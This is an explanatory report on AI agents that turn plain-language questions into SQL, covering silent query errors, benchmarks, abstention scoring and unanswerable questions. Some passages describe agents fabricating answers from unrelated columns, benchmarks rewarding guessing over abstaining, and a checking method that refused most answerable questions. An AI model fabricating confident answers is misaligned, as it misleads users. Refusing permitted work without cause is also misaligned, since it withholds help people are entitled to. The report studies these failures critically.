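# Reliability, abstention and confidence in AI agents that query structured data

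## How AI agents answer questions from databases, and why their errors go unseen

A data agent is a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT or Claude, that answers questions about stored data. A user types a question in ordinary language. The agent writes a database query, reads the result, decides what to do next, and eventually replies with a sentence that usually contains a number. *Data Agents* (Li and Luo, 2026) defines the term more broadly to include agents that also work on free text and other less structured data. This report covers structured data, which is stored in tables with fixed columns, such as sales ledgers, hospital admissions and laboratory results.

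Companies already rely on such agents. *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) describes one that OpenAI built for its own staff, on a data platform with more than 3,500 internal users and 70,000 datasets. In September 2026 OpenAI launched a general version for business customers. These agents appeal to companies because the person asking does not need to know how to query a database. But that person also cannot check the query, and a wrong query often produces an answer that looks exactly like a right one.

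### Tables, schemas and queries

A database table resembles a sheet in a spreadsheet. Each column holds one kind of fact and each row holds one record. Take an invented hospital whose database has three tables:

- `patients`, one row per person: patient_id, name, sex, birth_date
- `admissions`, one row per stay: admission_id, patient_id, ward, admitted_on, discharged_on
- `lab_results`, one row per test: result_id, patient_id, test_name, value, unit, taken_on, reported_on

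The schema is this list of tables and columns and the links between them. Here, patient_id links the tables because the same number identifies the same person in all three. A join combines rows from two tables by following such a link.

SQL is the standard language for querying databases of this kind. A query specifies a table (FROM), conditions on its rows (WHERE) and what to return (SELECT). Text-to-SQL is the task of turning a question in ordinary language into such a query.

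Suppose a doctor asks how many patients had a potassium above 6.0 in March. Potassium that high can disturb the heart's rhythm, so somebody might well want to know. Five rows in `lab_results` meet the condition (two columns left out):

| patient_id | test_name | value | unit | taken_on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | potassium | 6.4 | mmol/L | 2026-03-03 |
| 101 | potassium | 6.2 | mmol/L | 2026-03-03 |
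| 101 | potassium | 6.1 | mmol/L | 2026-03-04 |
| 102 | potassium | 6.7 | mmol/L | 2026-03-11 |
| 103 | potassium | 6.3 | mmol/L | 2026-03-22 |

The agent writes this query, which returns 5:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(*)
FROM lab_results
WHERE test_name = 'potassium'
  AND value > 6.0
  AND taken_on BETWEEN '2026-03-01' AND '2026-03-31';
```

The right query differs in its first line and returns 3:

```sql
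SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT patient_id)
FROM lab_results
WHERE test_name = 'potassium'
  AND value > 6.0
  AND taken_on BETWEEN '2026-03-01' AND '2026-03-31';
```

`COUNT(*)` counts rows, and each row in this table is a test. Patient 101 had three tests, so the query counts that patient three times. Because staff repeat tests when a result is alarming, the patients who worry doctors most are counted most often.

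Both queries run without an error message and return a single whole number of a believable size. "Five patients had a potassium above 6.0 in March" sounds as plausible as the same sentence with "three". A silent error is a wrong answer from a query that ran without an error message.

### The loop, and what it can repair

Older text-to-SQL systems wrote one query and stopped, whereas an agent can look at the result and try again. *Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents* (Song, Ward and colleagues, 2026) runs such an agent on a hospital database. At each step, the model writes out its reasoning and, if it needs one, a query. The surrounding software runs the query and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. This repeats until the model commits to an answer or declines to give one. On the potassium question, the loop might go as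 follows.

1. The agent reads the schema and picks out `lab_results`.
2. It writes the counting query with the test name spelled 'Potassium'. The database returns 0.
3. No high potassium in a whole month is odd for a hospital, so the agent lists the test names in the table and finds that the laboratory spells them in lower case.
4. It corrects the spelling, runs the query again and gets 5.
5. It answers that five patients had a potassium above 6.0.

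The loop found and fixed the spelling mistake because it

 produced a zero, but the answer is still wrong because nothing in the result revealed the counting mistake. Deployed agents also depend on visible signs of error. The one that Xu and colleagues describe investigates when an intermediate result has zero rows. *A Cost-Aware Agentic Architecture for NL-to-SQL over Nested Enterprise Schemas* (Varadharajan, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that goes back to the schema when the database reports a missing table or column. Neither check would catch the counting mistake, because a result of 5 is neither an empty result nor a database error.

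Varadharajan and colleagues do add checks for less obvious mistakes. After the query runs, a second model compares the question with the first rows of the result and rejects plain contradictions, such as hundreds of rows in reply to "how many tickets". It is told to be lenient, so it would very likely accept the 5 in the potassium case. Another check, made before the query runs, is better suited to that case. A model examines whether the query counts at the level the question asks about and removes duplicates in the right place, which could correct the 5 to a 3. But this check is also one language model reviewing another's work, and it can miss mistakes too.

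A query generated for one question in BIRD, a widely used set of text-to-SQL test questions, contains both kinds of mistake. The question asks how many of the clients who opened accounts at a bank's Jesenik branch were women. *SQLens* (Gong, Lei and colleagues, 2025) describes how the query spells the branch 'jesenik' and looks for the gender 'Female' where the database has 'F', so it returns 0 instead of 26. With both values corrected, the query returns 23, because it also matches client numbers against account numbers, a link that does not exist in the schema. An agent would probably recheck a result of 0, but it would have no obvious reason to recheck 23.

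Most wrong queries fail silently like this. *Reward Blindness* (Muraleedharan Nair, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tabulates the errors of four text-to-SQL systems on BIRD's 1,534 development questions. All four used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. The weakest system got 989 questions wrong; 835 of those queries ran and returned something, and 154 failed outright. The most accurate system got 497 wrong; 490 of those queries ran, and only 7 failed outright. Current models make fewer mistakes, but there is little reason to expect the silent share to shrink, since an agent can keep retrying queries that return an error.

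### Two questions with no clean query

Suppose the doctor then asks how many of these patients are allergic to penicillin. The schema has no allergy column, so no query over these three tables yields the correct answer. The question is unanswerable, and the agent should decline it. But the agent can still write a query that runs, using whichever column seems closest in meaning. Song and colleagues show an agent doing this. It queried an unrelated admission field twice and returned the contents as its answer.

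The doctor then asks how many recent admissions there were. The data exist this time, but "recent" could mean since yesterday, in the past week or in the past month, and a query needs a specific date. The agent that Xu and colleagues describe asks for clarification when a question is vague. If it gets no reply, it uses a default, such as the last seven or 30 days for a question about business growth. The query runs without error whichever date the agent chooses, but each date gives a different number. If the agent returns only the number, the doctor cannot tell which period it covers.

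### Where silent errors come from

*GRIPS* (2026) sorts wrong answers by where the error first appears: before the computation (wrong field, value, filter or join), during it (wrong aggregation, comparison or time condition), or at the end, when the system produces no usable query. Only the last kind is reliably noticeable. The others have fairly few causes.

An agent can easily pick the wrong column or table when several look alike. Gong and colleagues give the examples of a sales table with both gross_sales and net_sales columns, and a database with tables named dept and department. In the hospital, a sample taken late on 31 March may have a reported_on date in April, so the choice of date column can determine whether a patient is counted. Tang told VentureBeat that the model at OpenAI often chose a table too early, and that results improved when the prompt made it spend longer comparing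 candidates.

Joins go wrong in two ways. The query may link unrelated columns, as in the Jesenik example, where the database raises no error when comparing client numbers with account numbers because both are numbers. Or the query may link related columns but multiply the rows. Suppose the agent joins `lab_results` to `admissions` on patient_id, and patient 101 has two stays while the others have one. Each of that patient's three results now appears twice, and the count rises from 5 to 8. Xu and colleagues list joins that multiply rows among the common faults that "can silently invalidate results".

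The potassium mistake is counting at the wrong level, which database people call the wrong grain. *Putting Task Expertise into RL*, an August 2026 post by the AI company Thinking Machines, reports a similar mistake. The query is supposed to find how much a customer spends on average on book orders, but it averages the prices of single books instead of order totals.

In SQL, a missing value, or null, is neither above nor below 6.0, so a condition such as `value > 6.0` drops the row without notice. If a laboratory stores a null and a written comment whenever a potassium reading is too high for its machine, the count leaves out the patients with the most dangerous levels. Gaps in data collection can also mislead. In an example from Xu and colleagues, use of one ChatGPT feature appeared to dip in December 2025 because a logging fault had undercounted it since mid-November. The agent explained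 the dip correctly, but it had company documents to draw on as well as the tables.

Units are a smaller source of error. The same blood glucose level is 5.5 in mmol/L and 99 in mg/dL, so a query that compares the value column with a threshold but ignores the unit column will mix the two. Times also have units. Varadharajan and colleagues' system, for example, stored a rule to divide one dataset's timestamps by a million before converting them to dates.

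Some of the rules an agent needs are not written in the database. Red blood cells that burst in the sample tube leak potassium and raise the reading, so a hospital may have a policy of discounting such samples. An agent cannot learn that policy from a column called value. In the manual error analysis in *MCI-SQL* (2026), the largest group of errors arose while the model was writing the query, mainly because it misunderstood the business logic and set the wrong filters. Writing the rules down helps, but models sometimes ignore them. When Thinking Machines examined a sample of failures in a pilot, 24.2% came from the model ignoring information supplied in the question. One prompt defined sodium-free as sodium = 0, but the model wrote a query with sodium < 5.

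### Accuracy in late 2026

Researchers usually score these systems by execution accuracy, the share of questions on which the agent's query returns the same result as a reference query that the benchmark treats as correct. On the potassium question, the reference query returns 3 and the agent's returns 5, so the agent gets no credit. This measure can miss errors. Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026) point out in *ParSEval* that two queries with different meanings can return the same result on the one database used for the test. The two potassium queries would do so in any month when no patient had a second high result.

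The two main benchmarks for these agents are BIRD and XLANG Lab's *Spider 2.0*. BIRD's questions come with hints about what the columns and values mean. Spider 2.0 draws on industrial databases that often have more than 1,000 columns, and its queries can run past 100 lines. *Never the Number* (Wu, 2026) cites a 2025 result in which an agent on a leading reasoning model solved 21.3% of Spider 2.0's tasks, against 91.2% on the original Spider benchmark of 2018. XLANG Lab has since retired the original Spider 2.0 task setting. On the 547-question Snowflake version, the best score at release was 23.8%. By February 2026 an agent named QUVI had reached 94.15%, according to *What Does Tool Ablation Measure?* (2026), with the help of a prepared file that defines each database's measures and joins. *Argo-Bench* (Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati and colleagues, 2026) reports that the top score on the leaderboard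 was 96.7% on 24 September 2026.

Scores on BIRD have risen more slowly. The best entry in the same paper scored 82.4%, while BIRD reports 92.96% for a group of data engineers and database students. Part of the gap comes from the benchmark itself, in which auditors have found many wrong reference queries. On a corrected set of BIRD questions, Thinking Machines' model scored 91.37% with a single attempt and 92.97% when it voted among 16 attempts. The second score is 0.01 points above the human score, but the humans were tested on the uncorrected questions.

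None of these numbers can be assumed to hold for a database that does not resemble the benchmark. Varadharajan and colleagues wrote 900 questions over one company's production schema, where single columns contain whole nested lists. Their own system answered 91.7% correctly, and the next best system they tested answered about 37%. Tomitsuka and colleagues simulated a food delivery company with 235 tables and asked agents to act on what they found, by forecasting costs or banning fraudulent accounts. The strongest of 14 models, Claude Opus 5.5, solved 34.8% of the tasks. These tasks require much more than a correct query, so the figure does not measure SQL skill alone, but it probably better reflects what a business wants from a data agent.

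Kerner (2026) reports in *OpenAI's new data agent skips a benchmark* that OpenAI published no accuracy figure for the agent it launched in September. A figure would help a buyer choose between products, but it would help someone reading an answer much less. Wu writes that a system that is right 85% of the time but cannot indicate which 85% "has removed the analyst and kept the uncertainty". Suppose a hospital department asks 100 questions a week and its agent does as well as the best entry on Spider 2.0. Three or four of the answers will be wrong, in the same format and confident wording as the rest. Finding them would mean checking all 100, which is the work the agent was supposed to save.

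Raising an agent's average accuracy makes wrong answers rarer but no easier to identify. The average also hides how errors cluster. Of two agents with 97% accuracy, one might err more or less at random, while the other might err only when a question counts patients across repeated tests. Users could safely rely on the second agent for everything else if they knew this. But a doctor who mostly asks about repeated tests would get wrong answers from it far more often than 3% of the time, with nothing on the screen to suggest it.

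## How reliability is defined and scored

An accuracy of 97% doesn't show whether the agent could have declined the questions it got wrong, or whether it would get the same ones right on another run. Two definitions of reliability address these gaps. Text-to-SQL researchers look at what an agent does with each question and count a well-judged refusal as a success. A second group, borrowing from safety engineering, looks at how an agent behaves over many runs and under changed conditions.

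Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a claim of reliability needs a definition of failure, a description of the conditions the claim covers, and evidence that fits those conditions. Accuracy alone is not enough, because a figure such as 97% does not show whether a refusal counts as a failure or which kinds of question the figure covers. They count it as reliable behaviour when a system detects that its reasoning lacks support and declines to answer.

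### Answer correctly or decline

*TrustSQL* (Lee, Chay and colleagues, 2024) defines text-to-SQL reliability as the ability to handle any question correctly. The model should write a correct query when it can, and abstain when no correct query exists or when it would get the query wrong. In the hospital database, a reliable agent counts the patients with high potassium and declines the question about penicillin allergies. It also declines a question that needs a join it cannot work out.

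The definition addresses a practical problem. If a model never abstains, its users have to learn which questions it can handle, and the people who would gain most from asking in plain language are the least likely to know this.

### Consistency, robustness, predictability and safety

The other definition comes from Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They looked at how industries such as aviation, nuclear power and carmaking judge reliability, and found four recurring properties.

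Consistency means behaving the same way when nothing has changed. A doctor who asks the potassium question twice over the same data should get the same number both times. To measure this, Rabanser and colleagues run each task several times and take p, the share of runs that succeed. The task's outcome consistency is (2p − 1)², which is 0 when half the runs succeed, and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. Suppose the agent answers the potassium question five times, giving the right answer of 3 in four runs and a wrong answer of 5 in the other. Then p is 0.8 and the outcome consistency is (1.6 − 1)² = 0.36.

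An agent that wrongly answers 5 every time scores a perfect 1 for consistency, because the formula treats failing every time as being as consistent as succeeding every time. The formula also ignores differences between wrong answers, so an agent that wrongly answers 5, 8 and 0 on three runs gets the same score. The measure is therefore useful only alongside accuracy. Other consistency metrics compare the actions an agent takes, their order, and the time and money it spends.

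Robustness means staying accurate when conditions change in ways that should not matter. The doctor might write "people" instead of "patients", the database might return dates in another format, or a query might time out. The score is accuracy under the changed conditions divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1.

An agent is predictable if its confidence helps users tell its right answers from its wrong ones. If it reports 95% confidence in the potassium count and 50% in an answer that needed a difficult join, the doctor knows to check the second. Metrics for predictability include calibration and discrimination, which a later section explains.

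Rabanser and colleagues use "safety" in a narrow sense, to cover how often an agent breaks its rules and how much damage results. A data agent does little harm if it sorts a list the wrong way, but it may do a lot if it deletes laboratory results or shows patients' names to someone not allowed to see them.

They turned these properties into twelve metrics and applied them to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They tested the models on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service, and they used only the 26 of its 50 airline tasks that earlier auditors had found free of errors. Every agent attempted each task five times, with deliberate randomness switched off where the model allowed it. They also reworded the instructions, changed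 data formats, made tools fail at random and asked the agents to rate their own confidence.

Over those 24 months, overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA. Outcome consistency stayed low for every model, and smaller models often matched or beat larger ones. Most agents handled failing tools and changed formats well, but many still did worse when the instruction was rephrased. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse. Rule violations became rarer, and the most common were wrong charges and refunds. The overall score excludes safety because an average could hide a rare catastrophe.

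These results apply only loosely to data agents. GAIA is not a database benchmark, and agents in τ-bench look up and change records through ready-made tools, so they don't have to write SQL over an unfamiliar schema. A data agent's answers probably also vary between runs and between wordings of the same question, but the size of the effect still has to be measured on databases.

The same agent can also be reliable under one definition and unreliable under the other. An agent that always gives the same wrong potassium count is perfectly consistent but as unreliable as possible by the standard of Lee, Chay and colleagues. Text-to-SQL researchers mostly use their standard because it comes with a single score.

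### The reliability score

The reliability score, RS(c), gives each question a number of points:

| Question | What the agent does | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable | Gives the right answer | 1 |
| Answerable | Declines | 0 |
| Answerable | Gives a wrong answer | −c |
| Unanswerable | Declines | 1 |
| Unanswerable | Gives any answer | −c |

The agent's score is the average of its scores on all questions, usually given as a percentage. The penalty c is the number of correct answers that one wrong answer cancels. Lee, Chay and colleagues describe it as the ratio of the harm of a bad output to the benefit of a good one.

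*Reliable Visual Question Answering* (Whitehead, Petryk and colleagues, 2022) had earlier proposed a metric that penalized errors more than refusals, for models that answer questions about images. RS(c) extends the idea to unanswerable questions, where refusing earns a full point.

In a hypothetical test of 100 questions, 20 are unanswerable. Agent A answers everything and gets 70 right, so it makes 30 errors, including all 20 unanswerable questions. Agent B gives 47 right answers, correctly declines the 20 unanswerable questions, makes 3 errors and needlessly declines the other 30. At one point each, its right answers and correct refusals earn 67 points before any penalty.

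| | c = 0 | c = 1 | c = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 70 | 40 | −230 |
| Agent B | 67 | 64 | 37 |
| Refusing everything | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Agent A scores 70 − 30c and agent B scores 67 − 3c, where c is the penalty for each wrong answer. A leads only when c is below one ninth. A program that refuses every question beats A once c exceeds about 1.7, and beats B once c exceeds about 15.7.

Lee, Chay and colleagues use three values of c: 0, which gives no penalty for errors; 10, which they call moderately strict; and the number of questions in the test, which is strict enough that a single error outweighs everything else. *Overview of the EHRSQL 2024 Shared Task on Reliable Text-to-SQL Modeling* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2024 competition on hospital records that adopted the same score as its official measure. The winning team made only eight errors on 1,167 questions but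 scored about −712% at the strictest setting.

### When an answer is worth giving

The penalty also determines how sure an agent should be before it answers. Let p be the probability that its answer is right. Answering earns 1 point with probability p and loses c points with probability 1 − p, so its expected value is

p − c(1 − p).

Suppose for now that the question is certainly answerable. Declining is then worth 0, so answering is at least as good when p − c(1 − p) ≥ 0, which rearranges to

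p ≥ c / (1 + c).

If one wrong answer cancels c right ones, the agent should answer only when it expects its probability of being right to be at least 0.5 for c = 1, 0.8 for c = 4 and 0.9 for c = 9.

This is Chow's rule, named after work that Chow published in 1957 and 1970. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) explains that the original version sets a fixed penalty for declining. A right answer has no penalty. RS(c) gives the same rule. Compared with a right answer, declining under RS(c) loses 1 point and a wrong answer loses 1 + c. The penalty for declining is therefore 1/(1 + c) of the penalty for an error, or a tenth when c is 9, and the agent should answer when its chance of error is no higher than that fraction.

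The threshold rises slightly if the question might be unanswerable, because declining could then earn a point. Call the probability that no correct answer exists ε. Declining is now worth ε on average, and Song and colleagues derive the exact threshold from this:

p ≥ (c + ε) / (1 + c).

Here p is the probability that the question is answerable and the answer is right. With ε = 0.2, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.6 when c is 1, but only from 0.9 to 0.92 when c is 9. Song and colleagues' system screens out most unanswerable questions beforehand, so the correction changed none of their scores by more than 0.01.

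The correction matters most when errors carry no penalty (c = 0). Under the simple rule, the agent would then answer every question. The exact threshold is ε, so the agent should decline whenever the question is more likely to be unanswerable than its answer is to be right. Agent A had the highest score at c = 0, with 70 points, but it would have scored 90 if it had declined the 20 unanswerable questions.

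Chow's rule also depends on an accurate p. Suppose c is 9 and an agent reports 95% confidence on a group of questions where it is actually right 70% of the time. It will answer them all and lose an average of 2 points per question (0.7 − 9 × 0.3), whereas it would have lost nothing by declining.

### Scores that reward guessing

Most benchmarks in effect set c to 0 and include no unanswerable questions. A right answer earns a point, while a wrong answer or a refusal earns nothing. Lee, Chay and colleagues point out that the text-to-SQL benchmarks Spider and BIRD assume every question should produce a query. On BIRD, an agent that declines a difficult question scores zero, as does an agent that writes a query with an invented join.

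Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that grading answers only as right or wrong encourages language models to make things up. A refusal scores 0, the same as a wrong answer. At least one possible answer has some chance of being right, so the best guess has a higher expected score than refusing, however uncertain the model is. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded answers this way. They also argue that because developers use such scores to choose models and training methods, a model that abstains when uncertain tends to lose to one that guesses.

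The same team tested part of this in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). As a safeguard, four leading models of late 2025 answered each factual question twice and abstained if they judged their two answers inconsistent. Under ordinary accuracy scoring, the safeguard lowered every model's score. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, fell from 0.71 to 0.61. When the team added the scoring rule to each question and set the penalty for an error at 1, the safeguard raised all four scores, and Gemini 3 Pro rose from 0.46 to 0.55. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question.

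The experiment establishes that accuracy scoring penalises a measure that reduces errors. It does not show how much of the guessing in today's models comes from that pressure, which could only be tested by training models under different scores. Kalai and colleagues also concede that real users rarely state a penalty for wrong answers when they ask a question. For example, a doctor asking about potassium will not specify that a wrong answer cancels nine right ones.

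Stating the scoring rule in the prompt works only if models act on it. Moon (2026) tested this in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, using trivia questions and 12 versions of small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. When the prompt already stated a confidence threshold of 0.75, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, though a higher threshold should increase it. The models hardly responded to the threshold even when Moon told them the probability that their answer was right. So a model that often abstains when the prompt states a penalty for wrong answers may only be reacting to the option to abstain.

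Larger models respond more to the penalty, since the four in the experiment by Kalai and colleagues abstained more as it rose. Training may close some of the gap. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports that models can learn to follow a stated threshold, and attributes earlier failures to lost training signals and an unstable reward scale.

An operator can also apply the threshold in the software around the model instead of in the prompt. The software then withholds any answer whose estimated probability of being right is below the threshold. This guarantees that a stricter threshold never produces more answers, but the system can still choose badly which answers to withhold. When Moon adjusted the probabilities using one set of trivia questions and applied the same adjustment to another, the external threshold did worse at 0.75 than giving the model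 the option to reply "I abstain".

### Coverage and selective risk

A single score doesn't show how an agent reached it, so researchers also report coverage, the share of questions the system answers, and selective risk, the error rate among those answers. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) formally defines selective risk as the expected loss from answered questions divided by the probability of answering. Marginal risk is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of questions, so refusals don't count as errors.

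| | Coverage | Selective risk | Marginal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 100% | 30% | 30% |
| Agent B | 50% | 6% | 3% |

A product claim could accurately describe Agent B as "wrong on 3% of questions" or "wrong on 6% of its answers." A doctor reading one of its answers should use the 6% figure, because it excludes the questions the agent declined to answer.

Agent B could be Agent A with a confidence threshold. Suppose A's 100 answers are ranked from most to least confident, and the top 50 include 3 errors and no answers to unanswerable questions. Withholding the other 50 loses 23 right answers and avoids 27 wrong ones, which gives exactly B's results. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage as the threshold moves through the whole ranking. Risk falls as coverage falls if the confidence values are informative, but stays near 30% however many answers are withheld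 if they are no better than chance.

A model with high average accuracy may still be able to answer few questions at a low error rate. Whitehead and colleagues found that the best models of 2022 for answering questions about images were over 70% accurate. When the models abstained on questions where their own scores fell below a threshold, set to keep the error rate among their answers at 1%, they could answer fewer than 7.5% of the questions.

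Chow's rule is one way of choosing a point on the curve, and *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) describes two others. An operator can set a maximum selective risk and maximize coverage within that limit, or set a minimum coverage and minimize the risk. A hospital would probably find it easier to agree on a limit of one wrong answer in 50 than on a value of c.

Some studies compress the curve into one number by averaging the risk over all levels of coverage. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) warns against doing this with selective risk, because a few very confident errors dominate the average. If the agent's most confident answer is wrong, selective risk starts at 100%, whereas marginal risk over 100 questions starts at 1%. The paper recommends averaging marginal risk, which it calls generalized risk. By the paper's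 formula, an agent with 70% accuracy scores 0.15 if its confidence is random and 0.045 if it ranks every right answer above every wrong one.

### How the penalty reorders systems

TrustSQL shows how much the choice of c can matter. Lee, Chay and colleagues tested 14 methods on questions from four sources: flight information, university course advice, hospital records and Spider's mixed databases. Half of the test questions were unanswerable. The models, mainly GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and T5, are now old, so the useful results are the methods' rankings rather than their absolute scores.

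On the flight questions, the best method at c = 0 used GPT-4o to screen out unanswerable questions and GPT-3.5 to write the queries. Another method did the same but also had GPT-4o check each finished query and block it if it looked wrong. The counts below follow from the published percentages.

| | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| RS(0) | 88.9% | 54.5% |
| RS(10) | −2.5% | 51.4% |
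| Right answers to 476 answerable questions | 376 | 43 |
| Wrong answers to all 952 questions | 87 | 3 |

Adding the check moved the system from first place to 13th of 14 at c = 0, and from seventh place to first at c = 10. It removed 84 errors but also 333 right answers, which improves the score only if c is above about 3.9. The top system at c = 10 answered fewer than one in ten of the questions that were answerable from the database. Few people would keep using such a tool, and a buyer couldn't tell from its score of 51.4% how rarely it answers, so coverage should be reported next to the score.

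The 14 methods were each scored on four sets of questions, giving 56 scores at each value of c. Refusing every question scores 50%. At c = 0, 54 of the 56 scores beat that, but at c = 10 only two did. One was the 51.4% in the table, and the other was 50.1%, from a method that answered one Spider question correctly and declined the rest.

### Who chooses the penalty, and what the score leaves out

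None of these values of c is based on measured harm. Lee, Chay and colleagues define the penalty as a ratio of harm to benefit but estimate neither. For the 2024 competition, Lee, Kweon and colleagues write that c depends on how reliable the model needs to be, and use 10 as the main setting. Song and colleagues use 1, 4 and 9 to represent low, medium and high stakes. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty would ideally reflect real harm, but they consider this impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users.

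A single department can estimate the penalty c better than a benchmark designer can. Suppose a right answer saves a ward manager ten minutes of searching, and a wrong one takes two hours to trace and correct. Then c is about 12, and the agent should be at least 92% sure before it answers. If the same hospital used the agent to decide which patients to recall urgently, c would be far higher. Because the penalty depends on the use, a developer cannot set it once for all buyers.

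Developers could make the choice easier by publishing both the points earned before penalties and the number of errors. Anybody could then choose their own c and subtract c times the number of errors from the points, as with Agents A and B. This works if the agent's behaviour doesn't depend on c. If the agent becomes more cautious as c rises, the developer has to report both numbers for each setting.

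The score also penalizes every error equally. If the correct answer is 3, answers of 5 and 0 both receive the penalty c, although 0 might persuade a doctor that no patient had dangerous potassium levels. Kalai and colleagues call the division into right, wrong and "I don't know" a "false trichotomy" and defend it as a practical compromise. The score could be refined with severity weights like those of Rabanser and colleagues, who rate a rule violation as 0.25, 0.5 or 1. Someone would then have to grade the severity of every error. Rabanser and colleagues used a language model for this, but a language model can misjudge severity.

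A bare "I cannot answer that" also scores the same as a reply explaining that the database has no allergy column, although only the second helps the doctor decide where to look next. A wrong query gets a full point whenever it happens to return the right number, as the faulty potassium query does in some months. Pan and colleagues would count a correct answer from unsound reasoning as a failure, since a user who reruns the query next month could get a wrong number.

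Scores are also hard to compare between studies because they depend on the share of test questions that are unanswerable. That share is 50% in TrustSQL, 20% in the 2024 competition and about 3% in the hospital study by Song and colleagues. An agent that refuses every question earns a point for each unanswerable one, so its score equals that share. Suppose another agent declines every unanswerable question, answers 60% of the answerable ones correctly and 3% incorrectly, and declines the rest. At c = 10, the same behaviour would score 65% on TrustSQL's mix, 44% on the competition's and 32% on Song and colleagues'.

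The share of unanswerable questions can change whether a system scores better than refusing everything. On TrustSQL's hospital questions, one method withheld T5's query whenever the model gave any part of it too low a probability. With a penalty of 10 points per error (c = 10), it scored 49.8% on the answerable questions alone, where refusing everything scores zero. On the full set, half of which is unanswerable, it scored 36.6%, below the 50% for refusing everything. The method had answered about 7% of the unanswerable questions, and each of those errors scores 11 points lower than a refusal, because the agent loses 10 points instead of gaining one.

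Lee, Chay and colleagues consider any program that scores above zero deployable, including one that refuses everything. They accept that such a program would defeat the purpose of ordinary text-to-SQL, but argue that it carries no risk. Song and colleagues use the score for refusing everything as their reference point, which is a more sensible minimum.

Separate scores for answerable and unanswerable questions would be more useful, because readers could then weight the two by their own proportions. To do that, a hospital would need to know how often its staff ask for something its tables do not contain. The shares of unanswerable questions in TrustSQL and the competition do not indicate this, because they were chosen when the test sets were built.

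## Questions the data cannot answer

People who query a database through an agent often don't know which columns the database has, so some of their questions have no correct query. The agent has to detect these questions itself.

### What can be wrong with a question

TrustSQL contains five types of question that no query can answer. Lee and colleagues built three of them around columns that do not exist. An agent asked "What is the name of the nurse who took this sample?" could mistakenly return the patient's name, because the `patients` table in the hospital database has a name column. A question about penicillin allergies refers to data that the database lacks, though a hospital database could easily have held it. A question about the make of a patient's car has nothing to do with the database. The other two types require either a task that SQL cannot perform, such as forecasting, or outside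 knowledge, such as which drugs raise potassium.

Lee and colleagues left out ambiguous questions, because finding out what the user meant takes a conversation. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PremiseSQL*, include them. They sort flawed questions into four categories, which would look like this in the hospital:

| Category | Question | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear expression | How many potassium results above 6.0 are from March? | "From March" could mean taken_on or reported_on |
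| Unclear expression | What about potassium on the surgical ward? | The user could want a count, a list or an average |
| Contradiction | Which potassium results were below 3.5 and above 6.0? | A result has only one value |
| Contradiction | Which patients are allergic to penicillin? | The schema has no allergy column |
| Missing premise | How many patients had a potassium above 6.0 that day? | The question does not give the day |
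| Missing premise | How many patients had a serious result? | Nothing in the tables defines "serious" |
| Beyond the database | How many patients will have high potassium next month? | A forecast needs a statistical model |
| Beyond the database | Which drugs raise potassium? | The tables hold nothing about drugs |

An ambiguous question has a correct query for each reading and can be answered once the user chooses one, so it is not strictly unanswerable. Which questions belong in the last category depends on the agent's tools. An agent that can run statistical software as well as SQL could attempt the forecast, and most language models could name drugs that raise potassium, though not from the hospital's data.

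An empty result does not make a question unanswerable. If nobody had a potassium above 8.0 in March, the right answer is zero.

### How often models notice

Lin and colleagues took 1,800 questions from the benchmarks Spider and BIRD and paired each with a flawed version. GPT-5.1 wrote most of the flawed questions, and a second model and human reviewers discarded the unsuitable ones. For one of the nine kinds of flaw, the team left the question unchanged and hid part of the schema.

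Sixteen models answered all 3,600 questions under three prompts. The ordinary prompt gave the schema and the question and told the model to write SQL, though the reply format let it return nothing. The second warned that the question might contain errors and told the model to assess the question's validity first. The third stated that the question was flawed, even for the 1,800 sound questions. Two models graded the replies to flawed questions and agreed closely with human graders on a sample of 2,160.

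The table gives the share of flawed questions in which a model detected a flaw, and the share of sound questions for which it wrote a query.

| | Flaws detected: ordinary prompt | Warned of a possible flaw | Told of a flaw | Sound questions given a query: ordinary prompt | Warned of a possible flaw | Told of a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 49.2% | 67.3% | 85.3% | 98.4% | 96.9% | 78.8% |
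| GPT-6.1-Sol | 41.7% | 71.7% | 93.2% | 100% | 95.5% | 35.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 27.2% | 70.6% | 92.3% | 100% | 99.5% | 94.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 42.2% | 89.8% | 97.8% | 93.8% | 45.5% | 14.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 31.5% | 72.3% | 96.8% | 99.2% | 73.7% | 0.4% |
| Average of all 16 | 31.9% | 67.2% | 93.1% | 98.8% | 90.3% | 52.3% |

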